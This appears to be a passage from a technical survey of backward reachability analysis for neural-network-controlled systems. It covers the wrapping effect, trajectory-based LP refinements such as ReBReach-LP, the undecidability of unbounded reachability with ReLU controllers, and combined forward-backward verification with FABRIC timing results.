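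This is an example of the wrapping effect, in which each step encloses the previous result in a simple shape and then treats the extra states as dangerous. Here the error stops growing after one step, but it can also grow exponentially. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the target is an axis-aligned square with side 1 centred at the origin. The exact one-step set is the square rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 2. The box around the predecessors of that box has area 4. After eight steps the system has made a full turn, so the exact set is the original square, with area 1, while the computed box has area 256.

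With a neural network controller, a second source of error makes this worse. A larger target has a larger any-control set, so CROWN must bound the network over a larger region, and its bounds there are looser. On the double integrator, the last box that BReach-LP computed had an error of 21.96, so it was about 23 times as large as the tightest box around the sampled dangerous states.

### Following whole trajectories

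The remedy is to keep the original target in the query. For two steps of the rotating system, the query becomes

minimise x₁ subject to x′ = f(x), x″ = f(x′) and x″ ∈ T

The only box is now the one around the final set. Two 45-degree turns make a right angle, so the exact set is the original square. The query returns its sides exactly, which gives an area of 1 instead of 4.

In the scalar example, the two-step query still returns [−1, 1], because that is the smallest box around the exact set. But an analyst who asks whether any state in [−0.4, 0.4] enters T in two steps now gets the correct answer, "no", instead of the "yes" they would get with [−1, 1] as the target.

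ReBReach-LP, the refinement that Rober and colleagues introduced in their conference paper, applies this idea to LPs built from affine bounds:

1. Run BReach-LP for all τ steps, and store each box together with CROWN's affine bounds over it.
2. For each step from the second to the last, run CROWN again over the stored box, which is smaller than the any-control box.
3. Minimise and maximise each coordinate over whole trajectories. Each trajectory must pass through all the later boxes and end in T, and every control input must lie within the affine bounds for its step.

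On the double integrator, this reduced the final error from 21.96 to 2.74, so the last box shrank to about a sixth of its former area. The running time rose from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds, a factor of 2.5. The number of LPs rises from 2nrτ to 2nr(2τ − 1), which is less than double, so part of the extra time comes from the new LPs being larger. A five-step LP for the double integrator has 15 variables instead of 3.

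HyBReach-LP, from the longer article, combines the two passes. It uses all the later steps as constraints the first time it computes each box, which brings the number of LPs back to 2nrτ.

Joint queries are practical with LPs, but each additional step in a MILP adds another copy of the controller, with its own 0–1 variables, and another set of enclosures for the dynamics. Rober and colleagues therefore compute several steps one at a time, then solve one joint query that covers them, and repeat. Akinwande and colleagues describe a variant that goes back one step at a time, then uses each resulting box as the domain for its own step in a joint MILP. The smaller domains help for the same reasons as in domain refinement.

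The ten chained copies in INVPROP's double integrator test form a network with 21 layers, 20 of them hidden. A single step has 2 hidden layers. Because the number of layer computations grows quadratically with depth, a sweep over all 20 hidden layers would take about 100 times as many as a sweep for a single step. Reusing the limits already found for the later steps avoids much of this computation.

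Exact representations have no wrapping effect because they never replace the set with a box, but they grow with each step. Zhang and Xu explain that the size of an exact hybrid zonotope depends on the total number of undecided neurons over all steps. In the exact double integrator test from 2023, one step has up to 17 binary generators, so five steps have up to 85. Zhang and Xu limit this growth by capping the number of binary factors.

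### When there is no limit on the number of steps

For a fixed number of steps and linear dynamics, an exact method always gives an answer eventually. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every system with a ReLU controller whether it ever reaches a given target. The problem remains undecidable with three state variables, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state, even if the dynamics are x⁺ = u.

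The proof uses the controller to simulate a two-counter machine, a program whose only data are two nonnegative whole numbers, called counters. Its instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is 0. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it eventually stops.

The state holds the current line number p and the two counters, and one run of the network carries out one instruction. ReLUs are well suited to this. The expression

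ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

is 1 when p = k and 0 for every other whole number, so it can switch on the instruction in line k. Subtracting 1 from a counter c without going below 0 is ReLU(c − 1), and ReLU(1 − c) is 1 only when the counter is 0. If the target is the set of states whose line number is that of the stop instruction, the system reaches the target exactly when the program stops.

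This construction needs an unbounded domain because its counters can grow forever. Undecidability can also arise when the state is bounded. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier result by Siegelmann and Sontag showing this for networks whose neurons stay between 0 and 1. Such networks can store unlimited information in the digits of a real number.

The problem is still semi-decidable for many systems, including those with linear dynamics. An algorithm can check one step, then two, and so on. It will eventually find a collision if there is one, but otherwise it may run forever.

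Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but an analyst can still settle particular cases. The *DRIP* proof for the ground robot covers every future step because the one-step outer bound lies inside the obstacle. If part of the bound lies outside the obstacle, the analyst can compute further steps, but they may never settle the question.

### Joining forward and backward analysis

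Long horizons are difficult in either direction, so it can help to work from both ends. *FABRIC* computes F steps forward from the initial states and B steps backward from the target, where F + B is the total number of steps. Akinwande and colleagues outlined this combination in their earlier paper.

To prove that the system avoids an obstacle, the analyst checks that no forward box up to step F touches the obstacle and that the last one also misses every backward outer bound. In the scalar example with initial states [1.2, 1.5] and two steps, one forward step gives [−1.5, −1.2]. Neither interval touches T, and the second also misses the backward bound [−1, 1], so the system avoids T at both steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the analyst checks that the last forward box lies entirely inside an inner bound for that goal.

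The forward computation also helps check the domain assumption. The backward bounds need to cover only the states the system can be in from step F onward, and the analyst can test whether the forward box at step F lies inside D.

Akinwande and colleagues expect backward steps to take longer than forward ones, so they made at least three quarters of the steps forward. They used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for the attitude benchmark. The table compares the times in seconds with those of a purely forward method, which proves both properties in one run:

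| System and controller | Forward only | *FABRIC*, reach | *FABRIC*, avoid | *FABRIC*, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

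On TORA, forward analysis is so fast that the backward steps only add time. On the unicycle, *FABRIC* proves both properties in less than half the time of the forward method. On the attitude problem, *FABRIC* is about 1.7 times as fast as the forward method for proving avoidance alone, but slower for proving that the system reaches the goal, which requires an inner bound. It takes about twice as long as the forward method to prove both.

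Adding the two times may overstate the total, because both proofs start with the same forward steps. Since the two unicycle times are nearly equal, these steps probably take up most of the time in each proof, so computing them once could save a lot of time. It is also unclear how much of the unicycle speedup comes from going backward, because only 3 of the 50 steps are backward, and the time also depends on how the 47 forward steps were grouped (four groups of ten and one of seven). Akinwande and colleagues leave the best division between F and B to future work.

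*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis*, a 2025 conference paper by Xinyu Wang and colleagues, uses both directions to refine the domain in systems with linear dynamics. The scalar example shows why this can help. After one forward step from [1.2, 1.5], the state must be in [−1.5, −1.2]. A backward query for the next step can use this interval as its domain instead of [−3, 2]. The neuron is always off there, so the bounds on the controller are exact, and a single LP proves that no state in the interval enters T.
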